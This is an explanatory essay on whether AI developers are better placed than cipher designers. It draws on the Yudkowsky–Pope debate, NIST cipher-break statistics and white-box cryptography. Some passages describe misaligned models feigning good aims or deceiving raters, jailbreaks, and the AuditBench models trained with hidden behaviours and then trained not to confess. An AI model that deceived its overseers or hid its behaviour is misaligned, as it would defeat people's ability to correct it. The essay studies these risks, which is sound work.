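# Advantages AI developers have over cipher designers in defending their systems

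## The comparison with ciphers and the four advantages claimed for AI developers

A cipher is a procedure that scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Many ciphers that their inventors trusted were later broken by other people, and those who expect AI safety measures to fail often cite this history. One reply is that AI developers are better placed than cipher designers were. A developer can read and edit an AI system's inner workings, retrain it, return to an earlier version, test it at length before release, and choose the material it learns from. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what cipher designers could do, how much each of these powers has helped in practice, and whether developers keep them as AI systems become more capable.

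### Ciphers and trained models

A cipher's key is a secret value, which in modern ciphers is a long string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker without the key can always try every possible one, so designers make keys long enough to make this impractical. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Cryptanalysis is the search for a way to defeat a cipher faster than trying every key, and finding one counts as a break.

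Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, gives a beginner's example in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A programmer picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the message, and combines the two digit by digit using XOR, which gives 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. The output looks random, but applying XOR a second time undoes the first, so an opponent who correctly guesses a stretch of the message as long as the password can compute the password and read the rest. Making a cipher more complex does not fix this kind of weakness. The German Enigma machine of the Second World War passed each letter through a series of rotating wheels, and its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through them. Yudkowsky explains in *AI safety mindset*, on the explanatory website Arbital,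 that the reflector also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer supplies data and a measure of error, and a training method called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. As the model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers can train a safeguard into the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or add one outside the model, such as a filter that checks answers before the user sees them.

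### The analogy with security

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* starts from the point that an extremely rare flaw can still matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, that is one input in 10²³⁰⁰. Random testing at a billion inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe. But an intelligent opponent who understands the program chooses inputs deliberately, and may go straight to a bad one.

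Yudkowsky attributes the damage more to optimization than to hostility. Any process that systematically selects for unusual states will reach states that the designer never imagined. His argument extends from ciphers to AI because a capable system searching for the best way to achieve an aim is such a process, even if nobody is attacking it.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of responding. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer worried about theft of a password file encrypts the file, hides the encryption key somewhere else, and perhaps hides six more keys after that. The deeper skill is removing assumptions. The programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, so a thief who reads the file still lacks the passwords. Adding more weak defences is no substitute for this skill.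 Yudkowsky imagines an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, and an intern at the US National Security Agency who cracks them all in an afternoon.

His AI example is similar. Someone assures him that a self-improving system is unlikely to gain much power overnight while its operators sleep. He answers that the system's safety should not depend on guessing how fast it will improve. It should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval.

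The Arbital entry adds that a new cipher should be presumed to fail. A bridge that competent engineers design in good faith will probably stand, but a cipher has to survive every attack its opponents can think of, and surviving past attacks proves little about the next one. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme in the early 1970s that he thought no intelligence agency could crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in breaking ciphers. Yudkowsky applies the same presumption to AI because the system itself will optimize hard, earlier safety proposals have fallen short, and nobody has built a smarter-than-human machine before.

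He does not claim that the two cases are identical. "If everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary", he writes, though he calls that a large "if". His first line of defence is therefore an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, with containment as a backup, and he thinks security against an opponent far cleverer than humanity is unobtainable. He advises developers to avoid creating such an opponent at all, and claims that avoiding it takes a cryptographer's habits of mind. This is a much more careful analogy than saying that safeguards will be broken because ciphers are.

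A critic in the comments under the Arbital entry questioned that second claim. He thought it reasonable to assume that an optimizer may optimize very well, but much more speculative that impressive results from gradient descent may come with a malicious intelligence. He also complained that Yudkowsky had asserted that this problem resembles security without defending the comparison. Yudkowsky answered that evolution, a simple hill-climbing process, had produced humans whose goals differ from its criterion of success, and that an advanced system with the wrong aim might deliberately pretend to have the right one.

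### Pope's reply and its arithmetic

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, addressed the same weak point in March 2023, after Yudkowsky had restated his case in a podcast interview. He argued in part that machine learning resembles no older field. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a trained model and lose little performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually yields nonsense or opens a security hole. They can also add together the weight changes from separate training runs and get a model that is good at several tasks. These results show that trained models tolerate accidental or casual changes, but not that they can resist an opponent, which is all the kilobyte example is about.

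Pope's more direct argument is that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, does not look for ways around a method that works, because it is a fixed mathematical procedure. A security measure that stops 99% of novel attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers use their knowledge of it to design attacks that defeat it (called adaptive attacks). But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is, in his view, very close to a solution.

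If each independent attempt to break a security system succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, a 63% chance in 100 and a 99.3% chance in 500. An attacker who adapts can do better than this, because they may learn something from a failure and can repeat or publish a success, after which p for that attack is far above 1%.

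Pope's contrast is strongest for a developer who trains one model, because that developer makes one draw instead of five hundred and so faces a 1% risk. The contrast is weaker if many developers each train many models. If a hundred independent training runs each have a 1% chance of going wrong, the probability that at least one produces a model with bad values is the same 63%. How much this matters depends on how much harm one such model could do and whether anyone would notice it in time. Pope expects that developers could raise the 99% chance of success towards 100% by training several models and having them check one another, but this works only to the extent that the models do not share the same fault.

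The 99% figure is also an illustration, not a measurement, and it refers to the share of training runs that turn out well. If a model instead behaved well on 99% of *inputs*, an attacker could search the remaining 1% and would need to find only one that works.

Pope also argues that people tend to disagree about whether anything has broken in alignment, whereas a break in computer security is usually clear. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic drive was love of humans, learned from happy faces, voices and gestures. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he does not count the objection as a break, because it relies on untested beliefs about what reward does to a learning system. This difference between the fields is a fair point against treating alignment as a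 branch of cryptanalysis. But it gives little reason for optimism, because people who cannot agree on when a safeguard has failed will also struggle to agree that one has held.

### Two possible adversaries

Distinguishing misuse attackers from misaligned models makes the dispute easier to follow. A misuse attacker is a person who tries to make a model do what its developer forbids. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

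An attacker who wants to misuse a model looks very much like a cryptanalyst, and Pope did not deny it. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's training held up in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user. He argued that the adversarial effort came from the user, and that the model was not trying to defeat its own safeguards. That November, he and Nora Belrose went further in the essay "AI is easy to control", arguing that jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its developer's prohibitions, are no evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a method of controlling an AI.

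Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quoted the essay at length and disputed much of it. In the comments, the researcher Sam Marks said that he did not understand the argument about jailbreaks. He argued that if a developer wanted a model never to produce racist text, and a little adversarial pressure made it do so, control had passed from the developer to the attacker. Marks's description is the one that matters for the comparison with ciphers, because a broken cipher also still works but lets the wrong person read the messages.

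The positions on the misaligned model are closer than they look. Pope conceded that a sufficiently bad failure of training would create an adversarial intelligence in the form of the misaligned AI, and he later agreed that the security mindset would be appropriate from then on. But he rejected the idea that this possibility makes today's work on training adversarial, because a model that does not yet exist cannot interfere with the choices that decide whether it will exist. He also doubted that gradient descent would produce a model that manipulates its own training from within.

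His opponents reply that training searches through possible models for one that scores well, and that most of the scoring rules a developer might pick lead to a model with the wrong aims. On that view, the developer needs to be as suspicious as a cryptographer when choosing the data and the measure of error, before there is a model that could resist. Both sides accept that a misaligned model is an adversary and that gradient descent is not. They disagree about how often ordinary training produces a misaligned model, and the history of ciphers provides no evidence about that.

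### The four advantages and where the list comes from

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, largely because of what developers can do to a model. The passages Byrnes quotes and Belrose's reply to him describe four powers developers have, which later writers could contrast with the cipher designer's position.

The first advantage they claim is access to the weights. Developers have white-box access, so they can read and change a model's weights and activations and compute gradients through it, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Byrnes thinks everybody should accept this, and he notes that neuroscientists cannot do the same even for a mouse. He thinks everybody should also accept that explaining why a model answered "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work. Nate Soares raised a similar objection in *Quick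 takes on “AI is easy to control”*, and Pope answered that "white box" referred to optimizing a model, not understanding it.

Access to a model lets developers retrain it. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes objects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every such desire, so she did not think the example undermined the claim about gradient descent. She added that developers can cut a model's reasoning short or roll the model back to a previous state. For a model already in use, rolling back means replacing it with an earlier version.

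Belrose and Pope also emphasize testing. Researchers can run large numbers of experiments on a model in simulated settings and reset its memory each time, which makes the results reproducible and stops the model from adapting to the experimenters. Byrnes points out that this suits a model whose weights stay fixed after training, but a system that keeps learning on the job will come to differ from the one that was tested. Belrose suggests letting the model learn during the tests as well and observing the results. Byrnes doubts that standard tests could cover the variety of jobs in which such a system might spend years learning.

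Control of the training data is part of a broader claim that developers fully control a model's "sensory environment", meaning everything it reads or sees. Byrnes counters with the example of a physicist who lies in bed, thinks about string theory and works out something important. If future systems can do the same, controlling their inputs gives developers less control over their beliefs. Belrose replies that full control of the inputs would still matter a great deal.

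Marks was more worried than Belrose and Pope but agreed with most of their list. His own version includes white-box access, firmer control over what a model encounters in training and what it is rewarded for, and easier research into which alignment techniques work. He questioned when these advantages would be enough. He was optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about systems far beyond that level operating in the world where people could not easily monitor them. He also feared that training on human ratings would reward answers that look good over answers that are good, teaching models to deceive their raters. Developers could then have complete control of the reward and still use it to produce the wrong result. Belrose and Pope's answer to the problem of scale was that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next.

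Belrose and Pope compare the AI developer with people who try to shape other people. They write that if anyone could observe and modify everything in a human brain, it would be possible to calculate the exact changes that produce a desired behaviour, whereas parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Marks likewise lists advantages "that we don't have for humans". None of these authors was comparing AI developers with cipher designers. The comparison with shaping people suits the misaligned model, because the thing being controlled is also the possible adversary, as with a rebellious child. It applies much less to the misuse attacker, who is the cryptanalyst's nearest counterpart and whose mind the developer can neither read nor retrain.

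An advantage that AI developers have over parents may not be an advantage over cipher designers. A parent cannot inspect a child's neurons or rerun the same afternoon a thousand times, but a cipher designer wrote every step of the cipher and can run it on any input. Each of the four advantages therefore needs a separate argument before it can be a reason to expect AI developers to do better than the designers of broken ciphers did.

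## What cipher designers could see, test and replace

Cipher designers could inspect their work at least as thoroughly as AI developers can inspect a model, because they wrote every step themselves. A patient person could encrypt a message with pencil and paper by following a modern cipher's specification. The designer could usually give a reason for each operation, whereas nobody chose the individual weights of an AI model.

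### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher's opponents could usually read the specification too. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system".

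A cipher's key is short, few people hold it, and its owner can change it in moments. The design is in thousands of machines and known to everyone who built them, so an enemy will sooner or later learn it by capturing a machine, bribing an engineer or taking a chip apart. If the system's security depended on keeping the design secret, the owner must then replace the whole system rather than just the key.

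Most cipher designers therefore learned not to count the secrecy of a design as part of its strength, deliberately giving up an advantage. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep the weights secret, so it knows far more about the model than a misuse attacker with only black-box access. Kerckhoffs's reasoning implies that the company should not depend on this advantage, because a thief or a careless employee could end it in a day.

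### Security reductions

Cryptographers also have security reductions, which have no counterpart in AI. A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 gives a short example. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret prime numbers. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose somebody builds a machine that recovers messages from these remainders. Its owner could then find the secret primes as follows:

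1. Pick a random number r, square it, and give the machine the remainder.
2. Remainders of this kind normally have four possible square roots, and nothing in the remainder reveals which one the owner started from. About half the time, the machine will return a root s that is neither r nor n − r.
3. When that happens, the largest number that divides both r − s and n is one of the secret primes.

With n = 77 and r = 10, the square of r is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by n. If the machine returns 45, the difference from 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the prime factors of n. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring n, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer when n has many hundreds of digits.

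The same proof also shows how an attacker could learn the primes by persuading the key's legitimate owner to decrypt a few remainders of the attacker's choosing. The owner's answers would serve in place of the machine's. The proof does not rule out this attack, because a reduction covers only the kinds of attack that its author included in it.

It also depends on the underlying problem remaining hard to solve. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains that the digital signatures in everyday use rely on the difficulty of either factoring or a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would make both easy, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a search for "post-quantum" replacements.

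One candidate in that search, SIKE, shows how much a cipher's security depends on the exact problem behind it. In SIKE's underlying method, SIDH, two people each choose a secret map from one mathematical curve to another and publish the curve where their map ends. An eavesdropper who sees both curves has to find the map between them. But each person must also publish where the secret map sends two known points. Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)*, used those extra points to recover the secret. Slides by Hiroshi Onuki (2022), *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, written within days of the attack, noted that the version of the problem with the extra points had been broken, while there was no known attack on the version without them. A proof that SIKE was as secure as the version with the points would still have been correct after the attack, but it would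 not have protected anyone using SIKE.

Cryptographers disagree about how much reductions help. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) objects that supporters of a rule that designers use only schemes with reductions offer anecdotes instead of failure rates and don't say how to decide which problems are hard. Without some restriction on which problems count, a designer could satisfy the rule by proving that a scheme is as secure as itself. Bernstein also faults the other side for omitting failure rates, since a survey of broken "provably secure" schemes proves little without a count of how many other schemes broke.

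Even so, a reduction moves the risk from a new scheme to a problem that mathematicians may have studied for decades. AI developers cannot do this, because they would first need a mathematical definition of the harm a model must not do, and then a proof linking every way of causing it to a problem believed hard. Many ciphers also lack a reduction. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has none, and people trust it because many experts have tried to break it and failed.

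### Testing and public attack

A cipher designer can easily run a cipher billions of times on any inputs and repeat any run. Designers can use standard statistical tests to check whether the output contains as many ones as zeros, whether patterns recur, and whether changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the output.

A cipher must pass these tests, but passing them proves very little. If a product ignored the user's key and always encrypted with AES under an all-zero key, its output would look as random as that of AES with a properly chosen key, yet anyone who read the specification could decrypt every message. The tests detect regularities that their designers thought of in advance, whereas a cryptanalyst looks for any attack that the particular design allows. AI developers face a related limit when they test models on samples of inputs.

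Weakened versions of a cipher are more informative. Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, several times, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds before trying the full cipher. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard from 1977, has sixteen rounds, and Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version in 1989. Since the difficulty of that type of attack grows roughly exponentially with the number of rounds, designers can use such results to estimate how much security margin is left.

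The best evidence that a full cipher is secure comes from years of attack by people who would gain a reputation from breaking it. NIST organized this as a public contest when it chose AES, considering fifteen designs and standardizing the winner in 2001. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on those fifteen, that a submission had about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within twelve months. The winner has held up well as an algorithm, but the evaluation made at least one mistake. It treated table lookups, which AES software commonly uses, as safe from attackers who measure how long a computation takes, and this error was still causing security problems many years later.

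NIST's post-quantum contest offers a larger sample. In December 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions, mostly from professional cryptographers. Bernstein and Lange (2020) report in *Crypto horror stories* that other researchers had attacked eight of the submissions by the end of that month. One attack forged signatures for a scheme called WalnutDSA in under a second, and another decrypted SRTPI messages faster than the intended recipient could.

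By November 2023, Bernstein counted 33 of the 69 designs (48%) as broken. Attackers broke 21 during the first round of review, which lasted about a year, and later broke 12 of the other 48 (25%). NIST chose 28 of the original designs for the second round, and attackers have broken 10 of those (36%).

NIST required every scheme to be at least as hard to break as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possible key. Bernstein counted a submission as broken if published work clearly showed that the weakest setting proposed in its original 2017 version fell short of that requirement. He counted unclear cases as unbroken, so his figures could be well below the true rates. However, a submission could count as broken even if its stronger settings met the requirement or its designers had since repaired it.

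He also noticed that NIST had kept 10 of the 12 survivors that later failed but only 18 of the 36 that did not. If NIST had chosen at random and each scheme had failed independently, the chance of a result that bad would have been less than 1%. But the failures were not independent, because one paper broke four schemes that relied on related mathematics. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes over safe ones, or that the schemes it kept attracted more attackers. He helped design several entries and went to court to obtain NIST's records, so he is not a neutral judge of its decisions. The overall break rates don't depend on his explanation.

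Two late breaks show how long a weakness can stay hidden in a fully public design. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group of candidates when Ward Beullens published an attack in 2022 that recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE lasted even longer. According to Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, its underlying method dates to 2011, and NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Their attack appeared later that month. It broke the smallest of the settings proposed to NIST in 62 minutes on a single processor core and the largest in under 21 hours, and follow-up work cut the latter time to 11 seconds. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the scheme.

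These figures show a high break rate among designs that their own inventors had examined and considered ready, not among all ciphers designed by experts. All four schemes that NIST chose to standardize in 2022 were on Bernstein's unbroken list. Most of the failures happened before many people depended on the schemes, as the contest intended. An AI safeguard that only its developer has tested is in the same position as those 69 submissions, and its testing does not justify the confidence that people have in AES after more than twenty years of attack.

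### Repairing a design

Cipher designers could revise a scheme after somebody broke it, which is their nearest equivalent to retraining a model, but the results were mixed. Attackers broke Picnic, a signature scheme, in the first round of the post-quantum contest. Its designers produced a new version that avoided the attack, and NIST took that version forward. The designers of DME revised their scheme too, but cryptanalysts broke several of the newer versions as well.

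A repair can introduce a weakness. Bernstein lists an attack on a 2019 revision of the signature scheme qTESLA that did not work on the 2017 original, and reports the same pattern for another scheme, MQDSS. This is one reason cryptographers treat a modified cipher as a new one that needs its own period of attempted attacks.

Cipher designers lacked anything like gradient descent. No automatic procedure takes a list of successful attacks and adjusts a cipher until those attacks stop working. A person has to understand why an attack succeeded and think of a change that removes the cause. AI developers can skip that step, so they can correct a model much faster and with much less understanding of what went wrong.

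### Replacing a cipher in use

Once a cipher is in use, its designer usually cannot withdraw it. The cipher runs in other people's products, and both ends of a conversation must use the same cipher. If a bank upgrades its servers before its customers upgrade their software, it must either keep the old cipher available or refuse those customers' connections.

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how slowly ciphers have been replaced. DES had a 56-bit key, which became short enough for attackers to try every possible key. In 1999 a variant called Triple DES, which applies DES three times, became a temporary substitute until a stronger cipher was ready. AES arrived in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years later.

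SHA-1 has taken even longer to replace. It is a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and digital signatures normally sign the fingerprint instead of the file. If an attacker can construct two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding such a pair should have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but in 2005 researchers announced a method that needed fewer. NIST encouraged a rapid move to newer functions in 2006, restricted SHA-1 in new signatures in 2011, and now plans to finish removing it by the end of 2030, 25 years after the attack was announced. NIST (2022) says that security products that still list SHA-1 as an approved algorithm after that date will lose their current validated status.

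Cryptographers call the ability to make such changes quickly "crypto agility". The usual method is to keep the cipher in a separate software library, so that a programmer can encrypt a message without specifying a cipher, and an administrator can later change the cipher for every program at once. Programs can also carry a list of ciphers and agree on one at the start of each conversation. Barker and colleagues warn that every additional option adds code that might contain errors, and that an attacker who can interfere with the negotiation may trick both sides into choosing the weakest cipher on the list.

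A flawed cipher is much harder to replace in hardware. Barker and colleagues point out that nobody can change the functions built into an ordinary chip, which protects them from tampering but means that a flaw requires a new chip. A notorious example is MIFARE Classic, a contactless card widely used in public transport systems and office buildings. Its manufacturer ignored Kerckhoffs's principle and built a secret cipher with a 48-bit key into the card. In 2007 and 2008 researchers worked out the cipher, partly by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope, and then found ways to recover keys quickly. Operators who wanted a secure system had to pay for new cards and often new readers.

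An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user to another version without asking them to install anything. This is its clearest advantage over these cipher designers. The advantage disappears for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Recorded messages

A new cipher protects only the messages that people send after adopting it, because they cannot re-encrypt copies that an eavesdropper has already stored. The eavesdropper can keep those copies for years and decrypt them when somebody finds an attack on the old cipher or builds a better computer.

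A cipher must therefore stay secure for much longer than people use it. Suppose that medical records must stay private for 30 years and that replacing the cipher takes 23 years, as it did with Triple DES. The old cipher must then remain unbroken for 53 years after the replacement begins, to protect the last record sent under it.

The damage from breaking a scheme depends on what the scheme was used for. Rainbow produced signatures, so if people had adopted it, they could have ended most of the danger by rejecting its signatures after the attack. SIKE set up the secret keys for conversations. If people had relied on it alone, anyone with a recording of an old conversation could now recover its key from what the two sides had sent in the open, and no later upgrade would protect that conversation.

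Barker and colleagues describe a partial defence, in which two programs combine a traditional method and a post-quantum method to set up one key. An eavesdropper then has to break both methods. But the sender has to use this defence before sending a message, because it can't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded. Withdrawing an AI model has the same limitation, since it can't undo harm the model has already caused.

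### Constants and hidden trapdoors

A cipher does not learn from data, so its closest equivalent to a training set is the group of fixed numbers built into the design. The designer chooses every one of them, and a badly or dishonestly chosen number can make a scheme insecure even when all its steps look sound.

DES raised this suspicion from the start. IBM designed it in the mid-1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for breaking foreign codes. The cipher's main components are eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for their contents, and many people wondered whether they concealed a trapdoor, a weakness that only its creator knows how to use.

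Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. He had been on the design team, which knew by 1974 about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that academics did not describe openly until around 1990. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. Each round XORs part of the message with key bits k before it reaches the tables. If those parts are a and b for the two messages, the difference between the table inputs is (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k), which equals a XOR b, so the unknown key bits cancel out. If a given difference going into a table often produces a particular difference coming out, the attacker can follow a likely trail of differences through the cipher and work back to the key.

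The team chose the tables to make every such trail unlikely. For any difference between two inputs, 32 pairs of inputs have that difference, and the designers allowed no more than 8 of the 32 to give the same difference in the output. Each table on the trail therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most a quarter. Other rules made every trail pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. The best known attack needs a trail of twelve rounds, which means at least 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the chance that a pair of messages follows the trail is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 270 billion. In practice the attack needs around 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the victim's key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

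IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders had already found several of the same rules by studying the tables. The secret choices had made DES stronger, but for almost twenty years its users couldn't know this and had to trust an agency with an obvious motive to deceive them.

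Later events made the suspicion look reasonable. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that become keys. It relies on two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and the standard did not properly explain where Q came from. At each step the generator uses a secret number s to compute s × Q, most of which it releases as output, and s × P, which gives the next secret number. If whoever picked the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, they can reconstruct s × Q from the output after a modest search for the missing bits. They can then multiply it by d to get s × P, which gives them the next secret number and all later output.

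Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. Nobody has published the number d, and calculating it from P and Q alone is believed to be impractical, so readers of the standard could tell that a trapdoor was possible but not whether one existed.

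Designers often reassure users by taking constants from a source they could not have rigged, such as the digits of π, but this does not always make the scheme safer. SIKE started from a well-known curve that anyone could check, and that curve's special structure helped make the 2022 attack work. Castryck and Decru noted that every known way of generating a starting curve without a trusted person would give an attacker the information needed for the attack. Having someone choose a curve in secret might have blocked that version of the attack, but users would then have had to trust that person.

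The constants in a cipher fit on a few pages, so outsiders can at least examine all of them. The text an AI developer feeds to a large model is too long for anyone to read, and the developer did not write most of it. In this respect, cipher designers had more control than AI developers have.

### White-box cryptography

Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would know the system but not the key. But some products have to use the key on a computer that the attacker controls. A film-streaming program, for example, has to decrypt the film on the customer's own computer, where the customer can pause the program, read its memory and change its instructions. White-box cryptography is the attempt to keep a key secret from someone who can inspect and change the program as it runs.

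Designers usually merge the key into large lookup tables, so that it never appears in memory by itself, and disguise the values that pass from one table to the next. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first such version of AES in 2002, and other researchers extracted its key two years later. Researchers have also broken later public designs. In a contest that opened in 2017, participants broke every implementation submitted.

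Attackers can often recover a key without understanding how the program hides it. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency storage devices, describes an attack on a program from a 2018 contest that checks a password by encrypting it with a hidden AES key. The method, differential computation analysis, records what the program does while it encrypts many different inputs. The attacker guesses a small part of the key, calculates the intermediate values AES would produce if the guess were right, and checks whether the recordings correlate with them. A correct guess stands out statistically, and the attacker moves on to the next part of the key. Ledger wrote the program as a puzzle, so this example doesn't show how well the strongest commercial products, whose designs are mostly secret, would resist the attack.

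White-box cryptography is the closest precedent for safeguards trained into an open-weight model, because in both cases the attacker can watch and alter everything the defender built. White-box designers were protecting a short secret rather than a pattern of behaviour, but they could not keep it hidden for long, even though they had chosen every step of the program.

The table sets out how far cipher designers already had each of the four advantages.

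| Advantage claimed for AI developers | What cipher designers had | What they partly had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing the system | Knowledge of every step and usually of its purpose; security reductions for some schemes | Secrecy of the design, which opponents often overcame | Any way to read or alter the mind of the adversary |
| Retraining the system or returning to an earlier version | Freedom to revise a design before release | Replacement in software, often over decades | An automatic way to correct failures; a cheap fix for ciphers built into chips; protection for messages already recorded |
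| Testing at length before release | Unlimited repeatable trials, weakened versions to attack, and years of public cryptanalysis | Evidence about attacks that nobody had yet invented | A test that could rule out an undiscovered shortcut |
| Choosing the material that shapes the system | Complete choice of a small set of constants | Ways to convince users that the constants were honest | A way to shape the system's behaviour through examples |

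## Access to the weights

In the dispute over AI control, "white box" refers to two different abilities, optimization and reading. Optimization means using gradient descent to change a model's behaviour, which a developer can do without knowing what any weight does. Reading means examining a model's weights and activations to find out what it represents and how it reaches its answers. Cipher designers could not optimize a cipher in this way, but they could read one far better than anyone can read a large AI model.

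Pope told Soares in the comments under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that he and Belrose were writing about optimization, not interpretability (the study of how trained models work inside). They claimed that someone who can optimize a system from the inside controls it better than someone who can only influence it from the outside, even if neither understands it.

### Changing a model without understanding it

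A toy model shows how optimization works. Suppose it multiplies two input numbers by weights of 0.5 and 2 and adds the results. For the inputs 1 and 3 it gives 6.5, but the developer wants 6, so the squared error is 0.25. Calculus gives the rate at which the squared error rises with each weight, which is 1 for the first weight and 3 for the second. The developer subtracts one hundredth of each rate from the corresponding weight, so the weights become 0.49 and 1.97. The output falls to 6.4 and the squared error to 0.16.

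A single backward pass through a model computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, and it takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Someone who could only change a weight and observe the result would need a separate run for each one, so a model with 70 billion weights would take 70 billion runs for one step. A commenter on Soares's post similarly contrasted gradient descent with evolution, which cannot evaluate everything locally.

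Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, showed that a developer can change a model's behaviour in many ways without knowing where in the weights each behaviour lies. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Every copy then displayed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Many copies admitted the behaviour when asked, but did so much less often after further training not to confess.

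Developers can also use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. But anyone else who has the weights can do these things, including a thief or someone who downloads published weights.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights only according to how they affect the measured error on the developer's training examples. If a model would behave badly only in a situation that never comes up in training, that behaviour adds nothing to the error, so training does not push the weights away from it. Gradient descent also cannot correct an error measure that rewards the wrong answers. Even if Pope is right about optimization, then, the developer may still be unable to tell whether training produced the intended model, and examining the weights is one way to check.

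### Having the weights and understanding them

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes wrote that he was sick of arguing about the terms "black box" and "white box" and wished everyone would stop using them. He hoped both sides could agree that developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, but that explaining why the model gave one answer rather than another might take decades.

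He noted that engineers in other fields can usually explain their systems' behaviour much faster. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. Programmers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain odd behaviour in minutes. He did not think either statement should by itself make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

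The designers of DES knew the reasons for its lookup tables, even though they kept those reasons secret. An AI developer has no such reasons for the values of a model's weights, because training produced them. Interpretability researchers are trying to gain, after training, the kind of knowledge that a cipher designer has from the start.

Soares agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but he thought the slow pace of interpretability undermined it. He also expected researchers to notice wasteful or duplicated work inside a model long before they learned how to give it good aims, and developers to use those early findings to build more capable models. The first theory of how such models think would then have to hold for systems far more capable than those it was based on. It might fail there, as Newton's mechanics failed at very high energies despite its earlier successes.

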